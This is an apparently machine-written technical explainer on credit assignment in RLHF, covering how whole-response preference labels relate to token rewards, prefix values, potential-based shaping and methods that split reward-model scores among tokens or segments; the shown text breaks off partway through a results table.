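# Token-Level Credit and Prefix Values from Whole-Response Preference Labels

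## Why a judgement on a whole response says little about each token

A large language model writes a response one token (a word or a fragment of a word) at a time. The people and automatic judges who supply its training signal usually evaluate whole responses, either by choosing the better of two or by checking whether a final answer is correct. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods that use human preferences to change the model. Any such method must determine, explicitly or by default, how much each token contributed to the outcome, a problem known as credit assignment.

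A single mark, correct or incorrect, applies to a whole response, which can be tens of thousands of tokens long. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment for language models, gives typical response lengths of about 500 tokens for grade-school mathematics and 10,000 to more than 30,000 for hard competition problems.

### Generation as a sequence of choices

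The usual formal setting is a Markov decision process, in which an agent repeatedly observes a state, takes an action and collects a reward. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, map text generation onto it. The state is the prefix, meaning the prompt $x$ and the tokens so far. The action is the next token $y_t$. The language model is the policy $\pi$, which gives a probability to every possible next token, and the probability of a whole response is the product of these:

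$$s_t = (x, y_{<t}), \qquad \pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid s_t).$$

Choosing a token appends it to the prefix, so the only randomness comes from the policy's sampling. The reward is zero for every token except the last, where it is the score $R(x,y)$ of the complete response.

A toy model with two-token responses makes the later quantities easy to compute. The first token is A or B, each with probability 0.5. The second token is G or H, and the probability of G is 0.8 after A and 0.3 after B. Responses that end in G score 1, and those that end in H score 0.

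Many implementations of RLHF ignore this sequential structure. Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that they treat the complete response as one action with one reward, and do not discount the reward for the number of tokens before it. That is a reasonable description of the labels, but *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) points out that a method built on it can give no feedback on the choice of an individual token.

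### Preference labels and the reward model

A preference dataset consists of prompts, each with a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$. To get from these pairs to scores, most work relies on the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that every item has a hidden strength and that a judge prefers one item to another in proportion to their strengths. With strengths written as $e^{r}$, the probability of preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

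$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

A Bradley-Terry judge's preference depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores. In the toy model, the judge prefers A-G to A-H with probability $\sigma(1) \approx 0.73$, and this probability would be the same if the scores were 101 and 100.

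A reward model learns such scores. It is normally a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number, and training minimises the negative log-likelihood of the observed preferences:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big).$$

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) used this loss in the equivalent form $\log(1 + e^{r_{\text{bad}} - r_{\text{good}}})$. The paper called the extra layer a value head, but its preference models applied that layer only to the final token, so the loss did not train it to estimate the value of an unfinished response.

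In the toy model, a single label can reveal little about a token. Suppose a judge compares A-G with B-G. Both score 1, so the preference is a coin flip, even though A is the better way to start. A's advantage shows only over many comparisons. If the policy completes one response from A and another from B, the judge prefers the one from A about 62% of the time.

A reward model trained in the standard way also learns little about prefixes. In *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, Nikulkov (2026) trained seven such models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and recorded their outputs at the final token and halfway through each response. The final outputs identified the preferred response in 83.9% to 93.5% of pairs, and the halfway outputs did so in 48.0% to 60.1%, where guessing gives 50%. A loss that also trained the intermediate outputs raised the halfway figure to 88.9% for the largest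 model, so most of that model's shortfall came from the standard training rather than from a lack of information in the first half of the response.

### Value, advantage and temporal difference

The value of a prefix is the expected final score if a stated policy, the continuation policy, writes the rest:

$$V^{\pi}(s_t) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[R(x,y) \mid s_t\big].$$

In the toy model, prefix A has value 0.8 and prefix B has value 0.3. The bare prompt has value $0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.55$.

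Let $Q^{\pi}(s_t, y_t)$ be the expected final score once the token $y_t$ follows the prefix $s_t$. The advantage of that token is the improvement over an average choice at the same prefix:

$$A^{\pi}(s_t, y_t) = Q^{\pi}(s_t, y_t) - V^{\pi}(s_t).$$

The temporal difference compares the values on either side of a token, together with any reward $r_t$ that the token earns:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V^{\pi}(s_{t+1}) - V^{\pi}(s_t).$$

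Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, usually 1 for text, and the value after the end of a response is zero because no reward remains. In general, the temporal difference is a noisy sample of the advantage. For text, as Lambert notes, the two are equal because a prefix and a token determine the next prefix exactly. This holds for the true value function, while a learned one gives an estimate of the advantage.

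Now take the response A-H, which scores 0. A simple training method is REINFORCE, which multiplies one signal for the response by the gradient of the log-probability of every token in it:

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\Big[(R - b)\sum_{t} \nabla \log \pi(y_t \mid s_t)\Big].$$

The baseline $b$ is a typical score for the prompt. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method for training reasoning models, sets $b$ to the average score of several sampled responses, which is near 0.55 in the toy model. Response A-H scores 0, so both of its tokens receive a signal of $0 - 0.55 = -0.55$, and training lowers the probability of A as well as H.

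Differences of values tell the tokens apart. Writing A moved the expected score from 0.55 to 0.8, a gain of 0.25. Writing H moved it from 0.8 to 0, a loss of 0.8. The two add up to the same −0.55. The full set of responses looks like this:

| Response | Probability | Score | Signal for the whole response | Credit to first token | Credit to second token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-G | 0.40 | 1 | +0.45 | +0.25 | +0.20 |
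| A-H | 0.10 | 0 | −0.55 | +0.25 | −0.80 |
| B-G | 0.15 | 1 | +0.45 | −0.25 | +0.70 |
| B-H | 0.35 | 0 | −0.55 | −0.25 | −0.30 |

The agreement of the sums is no accident. Along any response each intermediate value enters once with a plus and once with a minus, which leaves

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} A^{\pi}(s_t, y_t) = R(x,y) - V^{\pi}(x).$$

Two responses to the same prompt share the term $V^{\pi}(x)$, so it cancels when they are compared. *TIS-DPO* (2024) uses this cancellation to rewrite the Bradley-Terry probability as the logistic function of the difference between two sums of advantages, one for each response. Preference labels are therefore consistent with this kind of token-level credit, but they constrain only the sums, so many other ways of dividing credit among the tokens would fit them equally well.

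The uniform signal still gives the correct gradient on average. Over many responses that begin with A, the first token receives +0.45 in 80% of cases and −0.55 in the other 20%, for an average of +0.25, which equals its advantage. For the second token after A, the uniform signal is +0.45 or −0.55, while the advantages are +0.20 and −0.80. The signal is 0.25 higher than the advantage in both cases, and an offset that doesn't depend on the chosen token doesn't change the expected gradient.

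Token credit can reduce noise. The uniform signal on A has a standard deviation of 0.4 around its mean of 0.25, so it takes 64 responses beginning with A to bring the standard error down to 0.05. The advantage is +0.25 every time. In this example only one other token adds noise, while a real response may have thousands. Zhang calls the uniform signal a crude approximation that nonetheless works for shorter responses, which is consistent with noise increasing with length.

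The saving depends on the right values, which depend on the continuation policy. Suppose the policy improves after B and now writes G there with probability 0.9. The value of the bare prompt rises to 0.85, and the credit for A falls from +0.25 to −0.05, although nothing about A or its continuations has changed. Nikulkov cautions that a prefix value measures the expected outcome after continuation, not the intrinsic quality of the text so far.

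### Critics, PPO and DPO

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm most closely associated with early RLHF, estimates these values during training. It involves four models: the policy, the reward model, a frozen reference model (usually the policy as it stood before this stage) and a value model known as the critic. The policy writes responses and the reward model scores them. In the set-up that *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) describes, the score goes to the last token alone, and every token also carries a penalty of $-\beta(\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t))$, which discourages drift from the reference model. The critic starts as a copy of the reward model and learns to predict the return from each prefix. Its predictions yield an estimated advantage $\hat{A}_t$ for each token, through an estimator that has troubles of its own over long responses.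 The policy then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big)\big],$$

where $\rho_t$ is the token's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote the response. The clipping removes the incentive to move that ratio far from 1 in a single round.

So PPO produces token-level credit, but all of it except the penalty comes from the critic. In *Pretrain Value, Not Reward*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) observe that the critic learns from a fixed reward model, without any new labels. They argue that one could just as well train a value model directly on the preference data, and they offer a proof that the two methods are equivalent. The proof assumes that both methods estimate the true values closely, which is the difficult part, so it is better read as a reason to try the direct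 method than as evidence that it works.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) dispenses with both the reward model and the critic. Its starting point is the goal of maximising expected reward minus $\beta$ times the divergence from the reference model. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives the known solution, $\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt, and this term cancels in the Bradley-Terry difference. What remains is a loss on the policy itself:

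$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right).$$

The labels still apply to whole responses. But a response's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so the implied score splits into one log-ratio per token. Some later methods treat these log-ratios as token rewards.

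### Token rewards and prefix values

A training update has to raise or lower the probability of particular tokens, so token rewards suit it. These are numbers that together account for the score of a response. A practitioner who wants to choose between unfinished responses during generation can instead use prefix values, which are the expected scores of those responses. If prefix A has a value of 0.8 and prefix B has a value of 0.3, that is enough to prefer A before either response is complete.

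Nikulkov converts values to rewards by defining each token's contribution as the score after it minus the score before it. He sets the score of an empty response to zero, so the contributions in A-H are +0.8 and −0.8, which sum to the actual score of 0. Starting from the expected score of 0.55 instead gives the +0.25 and −0.8 above, which sum to the actual score minus the expected score. The starting score affects only the first token's contribution.

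The reverse direction, from token rewards to prefix values, is harder in general. A prefix's value equals the token rewards already collected plus the expected sum of those still to come, over everything the continuation policy might write. When the token rewards are themselves advantages, the expected remainder is zero at every prefix (after A it is $0.8 \times 0.2 - 0.2 \times 0.8$), so a running total that starts at 0.55 gives the prefix values. When the whole reward is on the last token, the running total after A is zero and the expected remainder is 0.8. Estimating that remainder requires sampling continuations of the prefix and averaging their scores, or training a model to predict that average.

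## What response-level labels can and cannot determine

Suppose that response-level labels revealed the exact score of every complete response to a prompt. They would still leave open how each score divides among the tokens. This freedom has a precise form. If two token-reward functions $r$ and $r'$ give every complete response the same total, then

$$r'(s_t, y_t) = r(s_t, y_t) + \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

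for some function $\Phi$ on prefixes, called a potential, that is zero at the bare prompt and at every complete response.

To prove this, let $d = r' - r$, and define $\Phi(s)$ as the sum of $d$ over the response tokens in $s$. This is well defined because every prefix has exactly one history. $\Phi$ is zero at the bare prompt, where the sum has no terms, and at every complete response, where $r$ and $r'$ have equal totals. Appending $y_t$ to $s_t$ adds $d(s_t, y_t)$ to the sum, so $d(s_t, y_t) = \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$. Conversely, adding the differences of any potential that is zero at both ends changes no response's total, because the intermediate potentials cancel.

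The labels therefore leave one number free for every unfinished prefix after the prompt. The toy model has six token rewards (for A, for B, and for G and H after each of them) and four response totals. The two free numbers are $a = \Phi(A)$ and $b = \Phi(B)$, and every allocation that fits the totals has the form

$$r(A) = a,\quad r(G \mid A) = 1 - a,\quad r(H \mid A) = -a,$$
$$r(B) = b,\quad r(G \mid B) = 1 - b,\quad r(H \mid B) = -b.$$

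In a single response of $T$ tokens, the first $T-1$ rewards can take any values, as long as the last one brings the sum to the response's total reward. The only restriction is that tokens in a shared prefix must have the same rewards in every response that begins with that prefix, so A must have the same reward in A-G as in A-H.

Preference labels reveal slightly less, because Bradley-Terry preferences depend only on score differences. Adding the same constant to the total of every response to a prompt leaves the preferences unchanged. This adds one free number per prompt, so the toy model has three. The constant has to be added once per response rather than once per token. Adding 0.1 to each token's reward would raise a long response's total by more than a short one's, and comparisons between the two would show the change.

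*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves the corresponding results for general Markov decision processes, where several routes can lead to the same state. With unlimited data, exact totals determine the rewards of reachable steps up to a potential that is zero at the start, while Bradley-Terry comparisons of complete trajectories determine them up to a potential that is constant at the start. The ambiguity comes from labelling only complete responses, so collecting more labels of that kind doesn't reduce it. Comparisons of fragments would remove it. If a Bradley-Terry judge could compare the lone token A with an empty fragment, the judge would choose A with probability $\sigma(r(A))$, which determines $r(A)$.

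Skalse and colleagues also show that what the labels can determine depends on the judge's noise. A Bradley-Terry judge makes more mistakes when scores are close, so the sizes of the gaps can be inferred from the error rates. If the judge always picks the higher-scoring response, the labels give only the order of the scores. That order is enough to find the best response, but not to determine prefix values. Suppose that both toy responses beginning with B scored $m$, between 0 and 1. The order of the scores would be the same for every such $m$, but A, whose value is 0.8, would be the better prefix only if $m$ were below 0.8.

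### Equivalent allocations and their practical differences

The three columns of rewards that follow show different allocations for the toy model. The first puts all the reward on the last token ($a = b = 0$), the second uses value differences ($a = 0.8$, $b = 0.3$), and the third uses deliberately bad potentials ($a = -1$, $b = 2$).

| Token | Last token only | Value differences | Bad potentials |
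|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | +0.8 | −1 |
| B | 0 | +0.3 | +2 |
| G after A | +1 | +0.2 | +2 |
| H after A | 0 | −0.8 | +1 |
| G after B | +1 | +0.7 | −1 |
| H after B | 0 | −0.3 | −2 |

All three give a total of 1 to A-G and B-G and a total of 0 to A-H and B-H, so response-level labels cannot distinguish between the three.

They also share the same optimal policies. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved this in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, a paper on reward shaping, the practice of adding extra rewards to help a learner. For text, the reason is that the potential at the end is zero, so the rewards still to come after a prefix $s$ change by $-\Phi(s)$ whatever tokens follow. Hence

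$$Q'(s, y) = Q(s, y) - \Phi(s).$$

Every candidate token at a prefix loses the same amount, so their ranking and advantages stay the same under any continuation policy. This holds even for the bad potentials, which still give the correct values. Writing A earns −1 and then an average of $0.8 \times 2 + 0.2 \times 1 = 1.8$, for a total of 0.8. Writing B earns 2 and then an average of $-1.7$, for a total of 0.3.

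*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also shows the converse: apart from rescaling by a positive factor, no other change to the rewards is safe without further assumptions about the task. Other changes may still be harmless in a particular task, as lowering the score of A-H doesn't change which toy responses are best. But Ng and colleagues traced some well-known failures of reward shaping to bonuses that were not differences of a potential. For text, a bonus has the safe form exactly when it shifts the total reward of every response to a prompt by the same amount.

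The equivalence assumes a learner that takes all later rewards into account and estimates them well. The results differ for a decoder that picks the first token by its immediate reward and leaves the second token to the policy. With value differences, it picks A and has an expected score of 0.8. With the bad potentials, it picks B and has an expected score of 0.3. With all the reward on the last token, A and B have the same immediate reward, and choosing between them at random gives an expected score of 0.55.

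A learner that does look ahead will still learn at different speeds depending on the potential. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that, for several reinforcement learning algorithms, adding differences in a potential to the rewards has the same effect on the updates as starting the Q-values at that potential. In the toy model, value differences amount to an initial guess of 0.8 for both tokens after A and 0.3 for both tokens after B. The bad potentials amount to guesses of −1 and 2, which the learner must correct from experience. With enough experience the initial guesses stop mattering, but a training run may end well before then.

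With finite preference data, the usual error bound for a fitted reward model covers only the predicted difference between two whole trajectories, as Kang and Oh (2026) point out in *Offline Preference-Based Value Optimization*. The bound on the squared error shrinks in proportion to $1/M$ for $M$ labelled pairs, but there is no such bound for a single state or transition. They therefore avoid the usual value-learning loss, which compares predictions at each transition. To train values on the quantity that the preferences constrain, their loss computes the rewards that a value function implies and matches the totals of those rewards, pair by pair, to the reward model's totals.

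### Choosing one allocation

Since there is one free number for every unfinished prefix, counting the constant at the prompt, it takes one further condition per prefix to pick out a single allocation. A stated continuation policy $\pi$ supplies such conditions if one requires the average token reward under $\pi$ to be zero at every prefix. Starting from the allocation with all reward on the last token, the requirement is

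$$\Phi(s) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid s)\,\big[r(s, y) + \Phi(s \oplus y)\big],$$

where $s \oplus y$ is the prefix $s$ with $y$ appended. This is the equation that $V^\pi$ satisfies. Working backwards from the complete responses gives $\Phi = V^\pi$ as the only solution, and the resulting token rewards are the advantages of $\pi$: +0.25 for A, −0.25 for B, and so on.

Other conditions divide the reward among tokens differently. If the largest token reward at each prefix must be zero, these rewards are the advantages of an optimal policy. In the toy model, A, B and G then receive 0 and H receives −1, because a writer who always finishes with G does equally well from A or B. Token rewards derived from a language model's probabilities satisfy another condition, because those probabilities must sum to 1 at every prefix.

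The labels can't determine which condition to use. In *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe local credit as "weakly identified" when training constrains only the total, and warn that the resulting token scores may reflect formatting or other accidental correlates of success. To address this, they define the target as the probability of eventual success under the policy that generated the training responses. The target changes whenever that policy does, so they refit the model on recent responses.

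A dataset implies a continuation policy even when nobody states one. If a dataset contained the four toy responses equally often, the average final score would be 0.5 after both A and B. Those values are correct for a policy that writes G half the time, but under the actual policy the values are 0.8 and 0.3.

The credit each token receives depends on the policy used to compute it, but *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves that the advantages of any policy, used as step rewards, lead to the same best policy as the original rewards. This fails for Q-values, which some training methods use instead. Suppose B-G scored 1.2 instead of 1, making it the best toy response. The Q-values along B-G would be 0.36 and 1.2, which total 1.56. Those along A-G would be 0.8 and 1, which total 1.8, so a policy trained on them would learn to write A-G. Q-values count the expected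 score again at every token, which can change which response has the highest total. Advantages change every total by the same constant, so the ranking stays the same. The paper also constructs a case in which using Q-values this way loses at least 1/3 in expected score.

### Summed reward or regret

The argument so far takes for granted that a judge compares summed rewards. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, dispute this as an account of what people do. They studied comparisons between segments, pieces of behaviour that may begin and end partway through a task. In their alternative, people compare regret, which measures how far the decisions in a segment fall short of optimal ones:

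$$\text{regret}(\tau) = -\sum_t A^*(s_t, a_t), \qquad P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \sigma\big(\text{regret}(\tau_2) - \text{regret}(\tau_1)\big).$$

Here $\tau$ is a segment and $A^*$ is the advantage under an optimal policy. In one of their examples, a car is speeding towards a wall but has not hit it when the segment ends, while another car scrapes the wall as it escapes a crash. Summed reward ranks the first car higher because only the second has incurred a penalty, but regret ranks the second higher.

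Knox and colleagues proved that unlimited regret-based comparisons always determine the set of optimal policies, while comparisons of summed reward may not. For example, adding a constant to every step's reward changes no comparison between segments of equal length, but it can change whether an agent should finish a task quickly or never finish it. Knox and colleagues also collected judgements from online workers about a delivery agent moving around a grid. The regret model predicted these judgements better than the summed-reward model did, and the rewards learned with it led to better policies. This is fairly indirect evidence about text. The regret model also assumes that judges can recognise an optimal decision, which is less likely in subjects they know little about.

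For complete responses to one prompt, however, the two accounts predict the same preferences. Knox and colleagues note that the models coincide when transitions are deterministic and both segments start in the same state and run to the end of the task. In the toy model, responses ending in G have a regret of 0 and those ending in H have a regret of 1, so differences in regret match differences in score. The same holds for the advantages of a general policy $\pi$, as *TIS-DPO* showed and *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) also proves. Preferences between complete responses therefore can't show whether a judge is judging by totals or by regret, or what standard of writing the regret is measured against.

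The accounts differ in what they imply about a learned token function. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) argue that if people judge regret, the function that practitioners fit and call a reward is really an estimate of $A^*$. This mistake is fairly harmless. $A^*$ is the true reward shaped with the optimal value function as the potential, so using it as a reward preserves the optimal policies, and the discount factor stops mattering. Further reinforcement learning is wasted effort, though, because choosing the token with the highest $A^*$ at each prefix is already optimal. These conclusions hold for the exact $A^*$. A learned estimate may have a maximum other than zero in some states, and treating it as a reward can then lead to different behaviour from choosing the token it scores highest.

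The disagreement would also matter if judges compared unfinished drafts. If all the reward comes at the end, neither draft has received any yet, so a judge who compares summed reward would be indifferent. A judge who compares regret would prefer a draft whose errors can still be repaired to one with a mistake that can't be.

### Why outcome labels can still be enough

It would be a mistake to conclude that good training requires labels on individual steps. A learner needs to rank policies correctly, and any of the equivalent allocations allows that. Jia and colleagues give a finite-data version of this point. They compare outcome supervision, in which each trajectory in a fixed dataset carries only its total reward, with process supervision, in which every step carries its own. Their method fits a step-reward function $\hat r$ whose sums match the observed totals, fills in the missing step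 rewards from it, and then runs an ordinary offline algorithm. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the error in the estimated score of any policy $\pi$ satisfies

$$|J_{\hat r}(\pi) - J(\pi)| \lesssim H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C(\pi)\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

$J(\pi)$ is policy $\pi$'s true expected score, and $J_{\hat r}(\pi)$ is its expected score under the fitted rewards. $H$ is the number of steps, $n$ is the number of labelled trajectories, and $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of candidate reward functions, which must include the true one. The symbol $\lesssim$ means "at most, up to a constant factor". The coverage term $C(\pi)$ is the largest factor by which $\pi$ visits any state-action pair more often than the policy that collected the data. Guarantees for process supervision depend on the same term, so outcome supervision is harder by at most factors polynomial in $H$.

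Errors of opposite sign could cancel within the trajectories in the dataset but fail to cancel under a new policy. When many trajectories pass through the same state, however, different histories combine with different continuations. The totals can then be accurate for all the combinations only if the error accumulated before reaching that state is nearly the same for every history. This shared error acts as a potential for the state, and it also cancels under a new policy, provided that the policy visits states the data cover.

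The result extends to Bradley-Terry preferences, with an additional factor of $V_{\max} e^{2V_{\max}}$ for scores between 0 and $V_{\max}$. The exponential is about 7 when $V_{\max}$ is 1 and about 22,000 when it is 5. Jia and colleagues consider this dependence inherent in the Bradley-Terry model. When scores are far apart, the judge almost always makes the same choice, so the labels give little information about the size of the gap.

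Language models lack the structure that makes the coverage condition mild. Two different histories never arrive at the same prefix, so there are no combinations to mix. The last state and action together contain the entire response, so covering states and actions essentially means covering whole responses, as Jia and colleagues acknowledge in their discussion of DPO. In the toy model, a policy that always writes B-G uses B twice as often as the original policy, but it writes the full response $1/0.15 \approx 6.7$ times as often. If a new policy makes each token of some response 10% more likely than the data policy did, the full response becomes about 14,000 times as likely after 100 tokens and about $5 \times 10^{20}$ times as likely after 500.

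The comparison between outcome and process supervision still holds, because this ratio enters both guarantees, but neither guarantee is then of much use for long responses. Length also enters through a factor of $H^{3/2}$, so even at fixed coverage, doubling the number of steps requires eight times as many labels for the same bound. A neural network might do better by treating differently worded prefixes as nearly the same state, which would restore some of the mixing. The theorem does not settle whether this happens, so it would have to be tested empirically.

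## Dividing a reward model's score among tokens or segments

Since response-level labels do not determine how a score divides among tokens, any method that produces token rewards has to add a rule of its own. One common procedure builds the rule into a new reward model:

1. The model assigns a number to each token, or each short segment, of the two responses in a preference pair.
2. A fixed formula combines each response's numbers into one score.
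3. Training adjusts the model until the preferred response tends to have the higher score.

Another procedure leaves the reward model as it is:

1. An ordinary, fully trained reward model scores a complete response.
2. A formula splits that score among the tokens, often with the help of a by-product of the model, such as its attention weights or its outputs at earlier tokens.

In both cases, a reinforcement learning algorithm such as PPO can then train the policy on the resulting token rewards.

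### Learning token scores from preferences

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Preference-grounded Token-level Guidance for Language Model Fine-tuning*, train a model that gives each token a reward $r_t$ between 0 and 1. An aggregation function $f$ turns these into a response score, $g(y) = f(r_1, \dots, r_T)$. The loss accepts a ranking of $K$ responses, with the best first:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log \frac{\exp g(y^k)}{\sum_{i=k}^{K} \exp g(y^i)}.$$

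For two responses this is the Bradley-Terry loss, with $g$ as the score. The paper compares several aggregation functions, including

$$g_{\text{sum}} = \sum_t r_t, \qquad g_{\text{avg}} = \frac{C}{T}\sum_t r_t, \qquad g_{\text{max}} = C\,\tau \log \sum_t e^{r_t/\tau}.$$

$C$ is the average length of the responses under comparison, and it keeps the average on the same scale as the sum. The last formula is a soft maximum, which approaches $C$ times the largest token reward as the temperature $\tau$ approaches zero. Replacing $\tau$ with $-\tau$ gives a soft minimum.

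A sum of positive token rewards tends to favour long responses. Suppose one response has three tokens with rewards of 0.2 each and another has ten tokens with rewards of 0.1 each. The sums are 0.6 and 1.0, so the longer response ranks higher. Averaging the rewards instead gives 0.2 and 0.1, which ranks the shorter response higher.

Training can counteract this bias. To fit a judge's preference for the shorter response, a sum-based model could lower each of the ten rewards below 0.06. But length is an easy pattern for such a model to learn. If judges often prefer longer responses, a model that gives every token the same positive reward fits many of the labels, even though its rewards don't show which tokens matter.

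The soft maximum also has a length bias. Ignoring the factor $C$, it equals $r + \tau \log T$ when all $T$ tokens have the same reward $r$. At $\tau = 2$, the value used in the experiments, the two example responses get 2.40 and 4.71. Token rewards can't exceed 1, so a response more than 1.65 times as long as another always has the higher soft maximum, whatever its tokens are. The soft minimum has the opposite bias, because its length term is $-\tau \log T$. Dividing by $T$ inside the logarithm would remove both biases. As defined, the two functions are suitable only for comparing responses of similar length.

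One of the paper's two tasks avoids this problem by fixing the length. The policy writes five-token prompts that steer another model to classify text, so the sum and the average are equivalent. On news topics, the resulting prompts reached 82.8% accuracy with the sum and 83.3% with the soft maximum. The standard deviations were about 1.5 points, so this difference is weak evidence that the soft maximum is better. An earlier reinforcement learning method reached 79.7%.

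The other task is news summarisation, where lengths vary. The preferences came from an automatic metric, and the results were scored with ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with a reference summary. On the CNN/DailyMail dataset, the average scored 40.94, the soft minimum 40.78, the sum 40.70 and the soft maximum 39.98, against 39.16 for PPO. The order was the same on a second dataset, and the standard deviations for the four variants were at most 0.14. Yang and colleagues say the soft maximum did poorly because a few keywords rarely make a good summary. Its length term is another possible explanation.

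### Scoring segments instead of tokens

A single token is often a fragment of a word, such as "cod" or "redd", whose contribution depends on what follows. A reward model that reads from left to right can't see the later tokens when it scores the fragment. Yin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model*, therefore score short segments. A new segment starts wherever the next token is hard to predict, meaning that the entropy of the starting model's distribution exceeds a cutoff:

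$$\mathcal{H}\big(\pi_{\text{SFT}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<i})\big) > 1.75.$$

The reward model scores each segment, and training applies the Bradley-Terry loss to the average of the segment scores. During PPO, each token receives an equal share of its segment's reward.

These two stages are mismatched because the reward model is trained on averages while PPO maximises a sum. With the rewards from the earlier example, a reward model fitted to averages would score the three-token response higher, but its rewards sum to 0.6, compared with 1.0 for the ten-token response. Subtracting a typical reward from each token's reward fixes this. If the typical reward is 0.15, the totals become +0.15 for the three-token response and −0.5 for the ten-token one.

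Yin and colleagues do something similar, but their mean and standard deviation vary with the segment's relative position in the response. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which an automatic judge compares responses, the trained policy's length-controlled win rate was 31.05% with this normalisation and 19.64% without any. Its responses were also shorter with normalisation, averaging 2,257 characters instead of 2,446.

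### The weakest link

In mathematics, one mistake can make a long and otherwise sound solution wrong, and averaging scores across the solution hides the mistake. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, assume that an error spoils everything after it. A prefix has label 1 if it contains an error and 0 otherwise. Once the label becomes 1 it stays 1, so the complete solution's label is the maximum of its prefixes' labels. The training data are solutions marked by whether the final answer is correct, with no pairwise preferences or step labels.

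The obvious method is to predict an error probability $p_t$ after each step and fit the largest one to the outcome. This failed in the paper's preliminary experiments. The last prefix contains the whole solution, so the model learned to judge that prefix alone and gave a trivial output for all the earlier ones. To spread the training signal, the final method uses a weighted average that leans towards high probabilities:

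$$\hat p = \sum_t w_t p_t, \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{p_t/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{p_j/\tau}}.$$

For a two-step solution with predicted probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, a temperature of 0.2 gives $\hat p = 0.89$, close to the maximum. A temperature of 1 gives 0.65, closer to the plain average of 0.5.

The paper proves that at a low enough temperature, the expected loss is lowest when every prefix has its true label. The proof assumes a limit on how much more often error-free prefixes occur in failed solutions than in successful ones. In the toy model, if H counts as an error, B is an error-free prefix that occurs 2.3 times as often in failures as in successes. The ratio could be far larger on a problem that the policy almost never solves.

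The main experiments used a temperature of 1, at which even the true labels fit poorly. Suppose that the only error in a ten-step solution is in the last step. A perfect classifier would output nine zeros and a one, and the weighted average would be 0.23. The loss would then push up the classifier's outputs for the nine correct prefixes. At a temperature of 0.2, the weighted average would be 0.94.

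Even so, the method did fairly well at finding the first error in the step-labeled mathematical solutions of ProcessBench. Its average F1 score was 37.6 with a 3-billion-parameter model, against 30.9 for the next best method that learned from outcomes. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the scores were 40.2 and 38.1. Jia, Fang and colleagues chose the temperature using the step labels in one of ProcessBench's four parts, so the result on that part is somewhat inflated. With the larger model, the method scored lower than some competing methods on the two hardest parts.

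The premise fails when a model corrects its own mistake. The paper's main formulation excludes such solutions, although an appendix proposes an adaptation. A correct answer reached through faulty reasoning also gives a misleading label. The method's target also differs from a prefix value. In the toy model, A and B are both free of errors and get the same label, though their values are 0.8 and 0.3.

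### Splitting a finished score by attention

Splitting the score of a finished reward model avoids a new round of reward training. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* does this with attention weights, the proportions in which a transformer combines information from different tokens. The method, attention-based credit, takes the weights $a_t$ that the reward model's last layer uses when it computes the score, averages them over the layer's attention heads, and rescales them to sum to 1 over the response. In its simplest version it adds $a_t R(x,y)$ to each token's reward and also keeps the original score at the end, which doubles the total. A mixture keeps the total at $R(x,y)$:

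$$\hat r_t = \lambda\, a_t R(x,y) + (1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{1}[t = T]\,R(x,y), \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1.$$

The experiments compared this with ordinary RLHF and with a uniform split, which gives every token an equal share. The average rewards during training were as follows.

| Task | Attention | Ordinary RLHF | Uniform split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 8.32 | 7.21 | 6.60 |
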